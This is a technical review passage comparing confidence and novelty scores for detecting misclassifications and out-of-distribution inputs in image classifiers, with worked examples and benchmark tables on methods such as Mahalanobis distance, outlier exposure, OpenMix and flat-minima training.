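Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed a way to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions. They fit one more normal distribution to all the training features together, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the distance to it:

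relative distance = (nearest squared distance to a class mean) − (squared distance to the overall mean)

The distance to the overall mean uses the covariance of all the training features. In a direction where the classes don't differ, the class distributions and the overall distribution are nearly the same, so that direction's contributions to the two distances nearly cancel.

In the two-class example, the overall distribution has mean (0, 0) and variances of 5 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The point (2, 4) has a squared distance of 2²/5 + 4² = 16.8 from the overall mean, so its relative distance is 16 − 16.8 = −0.8. The relative distance of (0, 0) is 4 − 0 = 4. The point (0, 0) gets the higher score, as it should if the score is meant to detect errors. The relative distance has an AUROC for errors of 0.95, close to the best possible 0.96, however many irrelevant features the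 network has.

The relative distance still doesn't measure the probability of error. At (5, 0), where the chance of an error is only about 2 in a billion, it is 9 − 5 = 4, the same as at (0, 0). Subtracting the distance to the overall mean removes the effect of the irrelevant second feature, but the score doesn't compare the nearest class with the second-nearest.

Ren and colleagues designed the relative distance for new classes that resemble the known ones, and they tested it on OOD detection. On simulated data with 1,024 features, only one of which separated the classes from each other or from the OOD inputs, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.83 and the relative distance 1.00. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the new classes, the AUROC was 0.749 for the plain distance, 0.810 for the relative distance and 0.801 for MSP. In this network, OOD images were farther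 away than familiar ones in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions added about the same distance to both kinds of image, which made them harder to tell apart.

The plain distance also got worse at detecting OOD inputs as one of their networks became more accurate. They trained the network to sort DNA sequences into ten classes of bacteria and used sequences from other bacteria as OOD inputs. From early in training to the end, the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53. The relative distance improved over the same period.

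The relative distance was not always better than the plain distance. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the plain distance detected CIFAR-10 images slightly better (0.944 against 0.931). They suggest that fine-tuning makes most of the features useful for telling ID from OOD inputs, which leaves little for the subtraction to remove.

Li and colleagues argue that no such correction can fully solve the problem for OOD detection, because the useful directions depend on the OOD inputs. They used OOD images to choose the directions the Mahalanobis score measured, an unfair advantage that raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average for networks trained on ImageNet. But choosing directions to detect ImageNet-OOD made a small vision transformer worse at detecting textures and nature photographs.

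The features may also contain nothing that separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the two animals' features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.54.

Error detection is easier in this respect because the directions that matter are the ones that separate the known classes. An engineer can find them from the labeled training data without knowing anything about future OOD inputs.

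### Nearest neighbours, ViM and ReAct

The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a single cloud of points, but nearest-neighbour distance does not. It is the distance from a new input's features to the k-th closest stored features of the training images. A large distance means that few training images have similar features. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths.

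The nearest-neighbour score also tends to accept doubtful predictions in regions with many training points. In the two-class example, training points are about 800 times as dense around (0, 0) as around (2, 4), so (0, 0) has much closer neighbours by ordinary Euclidean distance and gets the better score. Its neighbours are split about evenly between the two classes. Their labels would show that the prediction is doubtful, but the score doesn't use them.

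ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary, then computes the residual, which is the part of an input's features that lies outside those directions. A long residual means the input doesn't fit the pattern of the training data. ViM scales the residual's length to the size of a typical logit and adds it to the softmax as the logit of an imaginary extra class. The more probable this class is, the more likely the input is OOD.

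Ranking inputs by the probability of the extra class is equivalent to ranking by energy minus the scaled residual. ViM therefore shares energy's weakness with close competitors, which raise the energy score even though they make an error more likely. In the two-class example, the main direction is the first feature, so the residual is 0 for (0, 0) and 4 for (2, 4), and it lowers the score of only (2, 4), the safer prediction.

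ReAct caps every feature at a maximum value instead of measuring a distance. It then computes the logits from the capped features and usually applies the energy score. The cap is meant to stop a few very large feature values from inflating the logits of OOD inputs.

The limit can also remove evidence about the class. Suppose one feature supports "cat", another supports "dog", and the limit is 2. If an image has the values 5 and 1, the features strongly support "cat", but ReAct reduces them to 2 and 1. The image then looks the same as one that started with 2 and 1, even though the prediction for the first image was much more likely to be correct. This loss of evidence and ReAct's use of the energy score may both contribute to its weak error detection in the benchmarks.

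### How reliable the scores are at OOD detection

Feature scores are unreliable even at OOD detection. For example, Lee and colleagues reported a near-perfect AUROC on the LSUN scene photographs, but it fell to about chance when Kim and colleagues removed the resizing noise.

Lee and colleagues found that early layers often worked better than the last one on LSUN and a small version of ImageNet. Resizing had made the photographs in both datasets noisy, and the early layers may have been responding to that noise. Earlier work cited by Kim and colleagues picked out the noisy photographs by measuring how much each pixel differs from its neighbours.

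But noise is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 0.982 to 0.518. Lee and colleagues had tuned the detector on a validation set that included 1,000 LSUN images. When they instead tuned it on adversarial images (familiar images altered to fool the classifier), its AUROC on the same noisy photographs was 0.823, compared with 0.758 for MSP. Kim and colleagues also used a smaller network and trained it on only 40 of the 100 classes.

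Even on simple artificial data, neither family of scores is always better. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compares MSP with the distance to the nearest training point on two artificial data sets of points in a plane. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. The classifier is most confident on those points, so MSP has an AUROC of 0, while the distance score has an AUROC of 1. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray ID points. There MSP has an AUROC of 1 and the distance score has 0.325, which is worse than guessing. The classifiers make no mistakes on the ID test points of either set, so these examples concern only OOD detection.

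Tajwar and colleagues then compared the scores on 16 real pairs of ID and OOD data sets, using a ResNet-34. Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 14 pairs, but on only 7 when they trained with a tenth of the data. They attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few examples. For 512 features, the matrix has more than 131,000 distinct entries, and a tenth of the CIFAR training set is 5,000 images.

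A later benchmark was much less favorable to Mahalanobis distance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, excluded the badly resized images and tuned each score on OOD images from classes that did not appear in the test. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet. The AUROC for OOD detection was as follows:

| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
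|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.587 | 0.694 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.463 | 0.660 | 0.497 | 0.675 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.802 | 0.829 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.750 | 0.817 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.774 | 0.937 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance was worse than MSP in all four columns, and combining several layers made it worse still. Relative Mahalanobis distance made up most of the difference. On near inputs, no feature score beat MSP by more than 0.014, so an engineer who gives up some error detection to use one may gain very little. The gains on far inputs were larger, especially for ViM and ReAct on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues found that ReAct lost much of its advantage on transformers, while the relative distance worked better on them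 than on ResNets.

### Large pretrained models

Mahalanobis distance gives some of the best OOD results with certain large pretrained models and fails with others of similar accuracy. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two transformers on NINCO, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet, with each detector's threshold set to keep 95% of the ID images. With a transformer that classified 84.5% of ImageNet correctly, the detector accepted 31% of the NINCO images as ID. With a more accurate transformer, at 87.1%, it accepted 58%.

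Müller and Hein attribute the difference to the length of the feature vectors. In the second model, the lengths varied much more than they would if the features were normally distributed. Images with long feature vectors got large distances whether they were ID or OOD, and images with short ones got small distances, which made them look ID. Even plain black images can get small distances, because they activate the network only weakly. Dividing each feature vector by its length before computing the distances consistently improved OOD detection across 44 ImageNet models.

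The length of the feature vector could also affect error detection. Doubling every feature roughly doubles the gaps between the logits, which raises the MSP. It can also increase the distance from the class mean, as moving from (2, 0) to (4, 0) does in the two-class example. In models whose feature vectors vary widely in length, the Mahalanobis score may therefore flag some of the predictions that are most likely to be right.

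*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compared a range of pretrained vision models and found that the relative Mahalanobis distance beat the plain one in most settings. The gains were largest for models without fine-tuning on ImageNet, which fits Ren and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning removes irrelevant directions. Accuracy again did not reliably predict OOD detection, since models could differ by more than 10 points in accuracy and still detect OOD inputs about equally well.

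These results for large models concern OOD detection. Jaeger and colleagues tested how well the plain Mahalanobis distance catches errors in a pretrained vision transformer, and it did worse than MSP on all six familiar test sets. The relative distance might narrow that gap, as it does in the two-class example, but real features are rarely as close to normally distributed as the example assumes.

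## Training a classifier to recognize outliers

A post hoc score can use only what an already trained classifier provides. Engineers can also change the training by adding auxiliary outliers, which are images that show none of the classifier's classes. This can improve OOD detection much more than a new score does. But it also changes the predictions on familiar images, so the classifier may make more errors, and its confidence may be worse at separating errors from correct predictions.

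### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give every class the same probability when it sees an outlier. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenMix*, write its loss as

log-loss on ID images + λ × KL(uniform, output) on outliers

where both terms are averages. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. With K classes,

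KL(uniform, output) = −(average log probability of the K classes) − log K

The penalty is zero when all the probabilities are equal. If a classifier of cats, dogs and horses gives an outlier the probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the penalty is 0.74. For 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07, it is 0.30. The constant λ, usually 0.5, sets the weight of the penalty. After training, MSP is the confidence score.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the output that minimizes this loss at an input x is

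output for class y = w × P(y | x) + (1 − w) / K

w = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ × p_out(x))

p_out is the density of the auxiliary outliers. The weight w depends only on the density ratio, so the resulting MSP combines the best ranking for detecting errors with the best ranking for detecting OOD inputs.

Suppose there are ten classes and λ is 0.5. One image belongs to its most likely class with probability 0.9, but outliers are twice as dense around it as ID images, so w is 0.5 and the MSP is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. A second image belongs to its most likely class with probability only 0.6, but no outliers resemble it, so its MSP stays at 0.6. The second prediction therefore ranks higher, although it is four times as likely to be wrong (0.4 versus 0.1).

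If w is 0.5 for both images, the gap in MSP shrinks from 0.30 to 0.15 but the order stays the same. If no outliers resemble ID images, w is 1 everywhere and nothing changes. So in theory, the damage depends on how much the outliers overlap with the ID data. A real network may also lose confidence on ID images that only share some features with outliers.

### Energy fine-tuning

Liu, Owens and colleagues proposed energy fine-tuning together with the energy score. It continues training an existing classifier on the log-loss and adds a penalty on the energy score S, where a higher S means more familiar:

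λ × (average of max(0, m_in − S)² over ID images + average of max(0, S − m_out)² over outliers)

ID images should score at least the margin m_in, and outliers should score at most the margin m_out. Kim and colleagues searched for the best values and chose 27 and 3 for CIFAR-40, and 15 and 7 for ImageNet-200. They list the smaller number in each pair as m_in, which is probably a mistake, because outliers could then score as high as 27 on CIFAR-40 without a penalty.

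The ID margin does not depend on how close the largest logits are to each other. An image with the logits 27, 0 and 0 has an energy score of 27.0, and one with 26.5, 26.4 and 0 has 27.1. Both meet a margin of 27, but the second prediction has an MSP of only 0.52. When an image scores below the margin, the penalty raises each logit in proportion to the probability of its class, so it raises two similar logits almost equally. This moves doubtful and clear ID images into the same range of scores, which makes errors harder to detect from the score.

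### Results on CIFAR-40 and ImageNet-200

Kim and colleagues tested both methods and three others that need no outliers. CRL teaches the network to rank training images by how often it has classified them correctly. AugMix trains on mixtures of edited copies of an image. EDL treats the network's outputs as evidence for a distribution over possible class probabilities. The table gives the accuracy and the AURC (times 1,000, lower is better) on ID errors. The percentages in brackets show where the AURC lies between a perfect ranking (0%) and a random one (100%) for a classifier of that accuracy.

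| Training | CIFAR-40 accuracy | CIFAR-40 AURC | ImageNet-200 accuracy | ImageNet-200 AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with MSP | 74.4% | 75.3 (18%) | 81.1% | 42.1 (14%) |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 93.6 (23%) | 83.2% | 34.4 (13%) |
| Energy fine-tuning | 68.9% | 161.9 (42%) | 80.8% | 74.1 (32%) |
| CRL | 75.2% | 68.5 (16%) | 81.9% | 36.5 (12%) |
| AugMix | 75.8% | 65.9 (16%) | 80.9% | 39.7 (12%) |
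| EDL | 74.4% | 73.4 (17%) | 78.0% | 46.3 (10%) |

On CIFAR-40, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by 1.58 points and energy fine-tuning lowered it by 5.51. The lower accuracy explains only about a quarter of the rise in AURC for outlier exposure and a fifth for energy fine-tuning, and worse ranking explains the rest.

In return, both methods became much better at detecting some new classes. The AUROC for textures rose from 0.707 to 0.977 with outlier exposure and 0.931 with energy fine-tuning, and for house numbers from 0.749 to 0.961 and 0.939. But the AUROC for near new classes fell from 0.722 to 0.711 with outlier exposure and 0.656 with energy fine-tuning. Both methods would therefore have made performance worse on both tasks if most new inputs were near ones.

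Kim and colleagues suggest that both methods hurt error detection because they train the network to give uniform outputs for outliers. This explanation fits outlier exposure, but the energy penalty doesn't require uniform outputs. A network can satisfy it by lowering all of an outlier's logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Part of the decline in error detection probably comes from the choice of score, since Kim and colleagues measured the fine-tuned classifier's error detection using its energy rather than its MSP.

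### How far the choice of outliers explains the reversal

On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure improved error detection, lowering AURC by 7.8. More than half of that improvement came from higher accuracy, and the ranking barely changed. The improvement was also less than twice the standard deviation between training runs, which was above 4 for both methods. OOD detection improved by less than two points of AUROC on every test set, compared with more than 20 on some CIFAR-40 tests.

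Kim and colleagues conclude that outlier exposure is sensitive to the choice of outliers. They chose the outliers for ImageNet-200 and CIFAR-40 by different rules. The ImageNet-200 outliers came from 394 other ImageNet classes, none of which shared an immediate parent category with a known class. The CIFAR-40 outliers came from 158 Tiny ImageNet classes, and they excluded only classes that matched a CIFAR-100 class or were a subtype of one. Close relatives of the known classes could remain, and this overlap would lower the network's confidence on familiar images.

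The ImageNet outliers were also full-size photographs from the same collection as the training images. Learning to tell them apart from the known classes may have taught the network useful features, which would explain the higher accuracy.

But the two benchmarks also differ in the network, the number of training epochs and the number of training images per class (450 and 1,250). Only a test that uses different outliers with the same classifier could isolate the effect of the outliers. Good outliers also can't be enough on their own, because energy fine-tuning used the same ImageNet outliers and still made error detection much worse. It even reduced the AUROC for food images from 0.807 to 0.635.

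### Why outlier exposure fails on errors

In *OpenMix*, Zhu and colleagues tested outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 300,000 random photographs as outliers, after removing all images of CIFAR classes. The table compares the AUROC of outlier exposure with that of ordinary training. The OOD column is an average over six data sets, including the resized LSUN photographs, whose artificial noise may inflate the average.

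| Data | Network | Errors, ordinary | Errors, outlier exposure | OOD, ordinary | OOD, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.980 |
| | WideResNet | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.923 | 0.986 |
| | DenseNet | 0.931 | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.849 | 0.838 | 0.742 | 0.863 |
| | WideResNet | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.780 | 0.901 |
| | DenseNet | 0.862 | 0.843 | 0.768 | 0.885 |

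The AUROC for detecting errors fell by at most 0.021 and hardly changed for two of the CIFAR-10 networks. Error detection worsened more at a practical threshold. A threshold that kept 95% of correct predictions let through 39% of the CIFAR-10 WideResNet's errors after outlier exposure, up from 30% before. The AURC also rose clearly for all three CIFAR-100 networks, and lower accuracy accounts for a third to a half of the increase.

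To explain this, Zhu and colleagues observe that outlier exposure lowered the average confidence of correct predictions and made the features of each class more compact. They measured compactness by dividing the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between class means. Compact classes leave more empty space for OOD inputs, which helps OOD detection. But misclassified images are much closer to the known classes than OOD inputs are, and making each class more compact can push them closer to correctly classified images.

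A lower average confidence would not do harm by itself, because an engineer could lower the threshold to match. The compactness argument is more convincing, but Zhu and colleagues did not vary compactness separately from the rest of the training. They also argue that too little compactness harms both tasks.

### The same problem in calibration training

Label smoothing is one of several calibration methods that worsen error detection even though they use no outliers. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested five such methods on CIFAR-10 with the same three networks and a ConvMixer, a newer type of convolutional network. All five lowered the average AUROC of MSP for errors on every network:

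| Training method | What it changes | Loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | Less weight on easy examples | 0.001 to 0.014 |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of training images and their labels | 0.017 to 0.038 |
| L1 penalty | Keeps the logits small | 0.015 to 0.037 |
| CS-KD | Makes outputs similar within a class | 0.040 to 0.051 |
| Label smoothing | Less than full confidence in the correct class | 0.060 to 0.089 |

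Some of these drops in performance depend on the threshold. Mixup lowered the AUROC on all four networks, but at the threshold that kept 95% of correct predictions, it let through slightly fewer errors on each. It must therefore do most of its harm among the more confident predictions, which matters most to someone who keeps only those.

In their 2024 comparison, Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by splitting the average log-loss into three parts. One part measures miscalibration, and another is unavoidable uncertainty about the labels. The third, called grouping loss, arises when predictions with different chances of being right get the same confidence. If half of the predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are always right and the other half are right 60% of the time, the confidence is perfectly calibrated but cannot be used to separate the two halves. Zhu and colleagues found that label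 smoothing improved calibration but increased grouping loss.

Label smoothing also shows that real networks can behave differently from the ideal solution of their training loss. Its ideal output has the same form as outlier exposure's, but w is the same for every image, so the ideal ranking by MSP would not change. The large drops in the table must come from how networks with limited data fit the smoothed labels.

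LogitNorm, an OOD method that fixes the length of the logit vector during training, has the same trade-off even though it doesn't train on outliers. It improved average OOD detection for all six combinations of data and network but lowered the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.013 to 0.081.

Adjusting the temperature after training had much less effect. Even when Zhu and colleagues chose the temperature on the test set, the AUROC for detecting errors rose by less than 0.003. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) disputes the general conclusion that calibration harms error detection. It gives each class its own temperature, depending on whether the network is over- or underconfident in that class, and reports better failure detection on some tasks. Separate temperatures, like separate thresholds, can correct for a bias that differs between classes.

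### OpenMix: mixing outliers with ID images

OpenMix changes both the label and the image in outlier exposure. It adds a "reject" class to the known ones, then blends each outlier pixel by pixel with an ID image:

mixed image = λ × ID image + (1 − λ) × outlier

mixed label = λ × class of the ID image + (1 − λ) × reject

Here λ is a random mixing proportion, usually close to one half. If λ is 0.6 and the ID image shows a cat, the target is 0.6 for "cat", 0.4 for "reject" and 0 for the other classes. The network also trains on unmixed ID images with their normal labels. At test time, the prediction and the MSP come from the original classes only.

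Training on pure outliers does little to help the network recognize its own errors, because they look so different from misclassified ID images. A mixed image contains some evidence for a class, but less than a clear photograph does, and the network learns to classify it with moderate confidence. The reject class takes the remaining probability, so the network doesn't have to spread it over classes that the image contains no evidence for.

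Zhu and colleagues tested the two changes separately. When they used the reject class but left the outliers unmixed, the AUROC for errors stayed the same or rose slightly in five of six cases, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about two points. When they used mixed images with a uniform target instead of the reject class, the AUROC fell in all six cases, by 0.021 to 0.054. Only the combination improved both accuracy and AUROC in every case.

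For the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, OpenMix raised the AUROC for errors from 0.931 to 0.948 and lowered the share of errors that passed the 95% threshold from 30% to 22%. The AUROC gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller, between 0.006 and 0.013. OpenMix also improved OOD detection, though less than outlier exposure did. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, the average OOD AUROC was 0.899 with ordinary training, 0.932 with OpenMix and 0.980 with outlier exposure.

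The content of the outliers may matter less than the mixing. Using Gaussian noise instead of photographs as the outliers still gave a notable improvement on CIFAR-10, although real images worked better. RegMixup, which mixes ID images with each other and uses no outliers, reduced AURC about half as much as OpenMix on CIFAR-10 and 84% to 90% as much on CIFAR-100. But it slightly lowered the AUROC for errors on CIFAR-10, while OpenMix raised it.

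### Flat minima

Zhu and colleagues' other remedy uses no outliers. It looks for a flat minimum, a set of weights whose small changes barely alter the loss. They combine two existing methods and call the result FMFP:

- Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then uses it to update the original weights.
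- Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights that the network had at several points late in training.

Zhu and colleagues reason that a correct prediction with a large lead over the other classes is hard to overturn by changing the weights slightly, so flat minima should go with large leads for correct predictions. This argument is incomplete, because a confident wrong prediction would be just as stable. They also noticed that the AUROC for errors can fall near the end of training while accuracy keeps rising. Averaging the weights may help by reducing this kind of overfitting.

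The measured gains are stronger evidence than the argument. These are the AURC values (times 1,000) for ID errors, all with MSP as the score:

| Data | Network | Ordinary | RegMixup | OpenMix | Flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 9.52 | 7.88 | 6.31 | 5.33 |
| | WideResNet | 4.76 | 3.36 | 2.32 | 2.28 |
| | DenseNet | 5.66 | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 89.1 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 67.1 |
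| | WideResNet | 46.8 | 40.4 | 39.6 | 37.0 |
| | DenseNet | 66.1 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

Flat minima had the lowest AURC in every row, although the lead over OpenMix was negligible for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet and the CIFAR-100 DenseNet. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, accuracy rose only from 94.30% to 94.36%, so almost all of the gain came from better ranking. The average gap between confidence and accuracy also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5 percentage points. Calibration and error detection can therefore improve together, even though many calibration methods make error detection worse.

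On Tiny ImageNet, the ranking improved less. The AUROC for errors rose from 0.865 to 0.869 with a ResNet-18 and from 0.862 to 0.877 with a ResNet-50. OOD detection usually improved too, but it got slightly worse with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, falling from 0.742 to 0.729.

Adding OpenMix to FMFP, which seeks flat minima, reduced the AURC further on CIFAR-10 for all three networks, for example from 5.33 to 3.94 with the ResNet-110.

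### Later recipes

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) groups FMFP and its successor SURE with training recipes that use flat minima, weight averaging and mixed training images. SURE, which was designed to detect errors, kept the flat minima and added the mixing of ID images. Li, Sha and colleagues extend it to OOD inputs with SURE+, a simplified recipe that adds newer techniques from error detection and OOD detection. They report that SURE+ is more reliable on tests that combine ID errors with OOD inputs.

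They also give an example of training that still favors one task. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. Accuracy rose slightly, and the network became better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD. But its AURC for errors got worse despite the higher accuracy, so MSP must have ranked its predictions less well. In OpenMix, the same method raised the AUROC for errors on CIFAR-10 from 0.901 to 0.935 with a ResNet-110, but there it combined ID images with outliers and assigned part of the label to the reject class.

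SURE+ also no longer uses MSP for both tasks. Li, Sha and colleagues evaluate it with two scores and two thresholds, so one score can reject OOD inputs while MSP catches errors among the rest.

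## When another score beats maximum softmax probability

A novelty score can be the better choice for a system that receives many inputs from new classes, because MSP's advantage is in detecting errors on known classes. MSP can also do badly on known classes if rounding, the training method or noise in the image has distorted the softmax probabilities.

### How many novel inputs it takes

A system in use has to catch both errors on ID inputs and inputs from new classes. The AUROC for separating all these bad inputs from the correct predictions is an average over the bad inputs. If ID errors make up a share w of them,

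AUROC = w × AUROC on errors + (1 − w) × AUROC on new classes

Suppose MSP has an AUROC of 0.87 on errors and 0.80 on new classes, while energy has 0.84 and 0.86. Energy is 0.03 lower on errors and 0.06 higher on new classes, so the two scores tie when errors are twice as common as new-class inputs (w = 2/3), each with an overall AUROC of 0.847.

The number of errors depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier gets a share e of the ID inputs wrong, and a share n of all inputs come from new classes, energy is better when

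0.06 × n > 0.03 × e × (1 − n)

| Error rate on ID inputs | Share of new-class inputs at which the scores tie |
|---|---|
| 40% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

An accurate classifier makes few errors that energy could miss, so even a small share of new-class inputs can make energy the better score. The calculation also assumes that all wrong answers do equal harm. If a wrong answer on a new-class input did twice as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even share at a 20% error rate would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%.

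The video classifiers tested by Liu, Dong and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the break-even share. Their HMDB51 classifier misclassified 13.8% of familiar clips. MSP beat energy by 0.033 at detecting those errors, and energy beat MSP by 0.025 at detecting OOD inputs, so the two scores break even when about 15% of inputs are OOD. The estimate is rough because the OOD figure counts misclassified familiar clips as good inputs, and the two tests may have used different classifiers.

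Some classifiers may have no break-even point. Kalita and Singh tested OOD detection on 14 networks trained directly on CIFAR-10. With house numbers as the new classes, the AUROC was 0.890 for MSP and 0.889 for energy, and with CIFAR-100 images it was 0.853 for both. If energy detects these networks' errors less well than MSP does, as it did in other tests on CIFAR-10, it would not be the better score for any share of novel inputs.

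An engineer therefore needs to know how much a novelty score gains on the novel inputs the system will receive. Novelty scores usually did better on the far new classes in FD-Shifts, but those classes are the favorable case for them. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so the break-even share at a particular threshold can be different.

### Tests that mix errors and new classes

Li, Sha and colleagues tested scores on mixtures of ID and OOD images and counted an OOD image as an error whenever the system kept it. They used a ResNet-18 with 77.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and DeiT-B, a vision transformer with 81.8% accuracy on ImageNet. They tuned each score on validation images of both kinds. The table gives the AURC (times 1,000, lower is better). Coverage here is the share of ID images kept, so the values are comparable only within a column.

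| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Maximum logit | 204 | 346 | 303 | 157 |
| Energy | 206 | 346 | 356 | 214 |
| ODIN | 220 | 359 | 322 | 192 |
| ReAct | 214 | 336 | 291 | 132 |
| Mahalanobis | 340 | 465 | 252 | 99 |
| Nearest neighbour | 221 | 347 | 261 | 103 |
| ViM | 271 | 359 | 300 | 140 |
| KL matching | 306 | 525 | 249 | 93 |

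The full comparison has 12 novelty scores, including four that are not in the table. None of the 12 beat MSP in either test with near new classes, although maximum logit and energy were too close to MSP on CIFAR-100 for the difference to mean much. With far new classes, seven of the 12 beat MSP on CIFAR-100, but only KL matching did on ImageNet. KL matching compares the softmax output for an input with the typical output for each class.

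The CIFAR-100 results fit the break-even calculation. Energy detects errors less well than MSP, but its advantage on far inputs is large enough to make it better overall when there are many of them. This is consistent with the finding that MSP is better for errors on known classes, because novel inputs make up much of the test.

The ImageNet results show that having many novel inputs is not always enough for energy to beat MSP. One of the near sets, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images, about as many as the ImageNet test set. With the illustrative AUROC values, energy would easily beat MSP on such a mixture, but it did much worse. Compared with those values, energy must have had a much larger disadvantage on errors or a smaller advantage, if any, on new classes.

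MSP's AURC on CIFAR-100 was higher for far inputs than for near ones, even though far inputs are normally easier to detect. This is likely because the far test sets are larger. They include large collections of handwritten digits and house numbers, and adding OOD images to a test raises the AURC of every score.

### Using two scores

A system can also combine a softmax score with a novelty score. SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis proposed in 2022, adjusts MSP or the entropy of the softmax output using a second score computed from the features, such as the residual used in ViM. In the mixed tests, SIRC with MSP and the residual did slightly better than MSP on CIFAR-100, with an AURC of 199 for near inputs and 355 for far ones. On ImageNet it did slightly worse, with AURCs of 245 and 103. Narasimhan and colleagues' rule, which also combines the two kinds of information, gave similar results with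 the residual.

Another option is to keep the scores separate and accept a prediction only if its novelty score and its MSP each exceed their own threshold. The system can then reject both confident predictions on unfamiliar images and doubtful predictions on familiar ones, without having to rank one kind against the other.

To measure this rule, Li, Sha and colleagues try many pairs of thresholds, find the lowest error rate at each coverage, and average those error rates. The results, again times 1,000, were as follows:

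| Scores | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 202 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| MSP and energy | 198 | 342 | 241 | 98 |
| MSP and Mahalanobis | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |
| MSP and nearest neighbour | 197 | 335 | 229 | 79 |
| MSP and ViM | 198 | 321 | 232 | 82 |

Adding Mahalanobis distance to MSP lowered the AURC on far ImageNet inputs from 98 to 77, although Mahalanobis distance alone was no better than MSP. The two scores must therefore catch different bad inputs. For near inputs on CIFAR-100, the gains from adding any second score were at most about 3%.

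The two-score result cannot be worse than the MSP result, because setting a very low threshold on the second score removes its effect. The two-score result is also a best case, because the method uses the test labels to choose the best pair of thresholds for each coverage. With enough pairs to choose from, even a useless second score could appear to help slightly by chance.

A fairer test fixes the thresholds in advance. Li, Sha and colleagues chose them on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 images, then applied them to the CIFAR-100 test set mixed with handwritten digits from MNIST. The novelty score was ReAct. They measured the result with F1, the harmonic mean of two shares. One is the share of kept predictions that are correct, and the other is the number of correct predictions kept divided by the number of ID images. Higher is better, and the values are percentages:

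| Rule | Thresholds from validation data | Best thresholds for the test set |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still helped, but the gain over MSP was 1.6 points instead of the 4.7 that the best thresholds would have given. The thresholds transferred badly because the validation set contained near inputs and the test set contained far ones. The best MSP threshold was 0.93 on the validation set but 0.37 on the test set, where ReAct would have accounted for most of the rejections.

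This is a single test, and its mix of images favors novelty scores. The digits must have outnumbered the familiar photographs by more than three to one, because otherwise keeping every prediction would have given a higher F1 than the best MSP threshold did.

In an appendix, Li, Sha and colleagues compare MSP, ReAct and ViM as the error score and conclude that MSP is the most reliable choice. Their comparison doesn't support this conclusion, although the other evidence does. A prediction must pass both thresholds, so swapping the roles of two scores should change nothing. Yet with far inputs, the published AURC is 331 when ReAct is the novelty score and MSP the error score, and 368 when the roles are swapped. The second value is the same as for MSP alone, as if the threshold on ReAct had never rejected anything.

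### Rounding errors

Even when every bad input is an ordinary error, a novelty score can beat MSP if something has damaged the softmax probabilities. The simplest kind of damage is rounding. Let m be the largest logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other logits. Then

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

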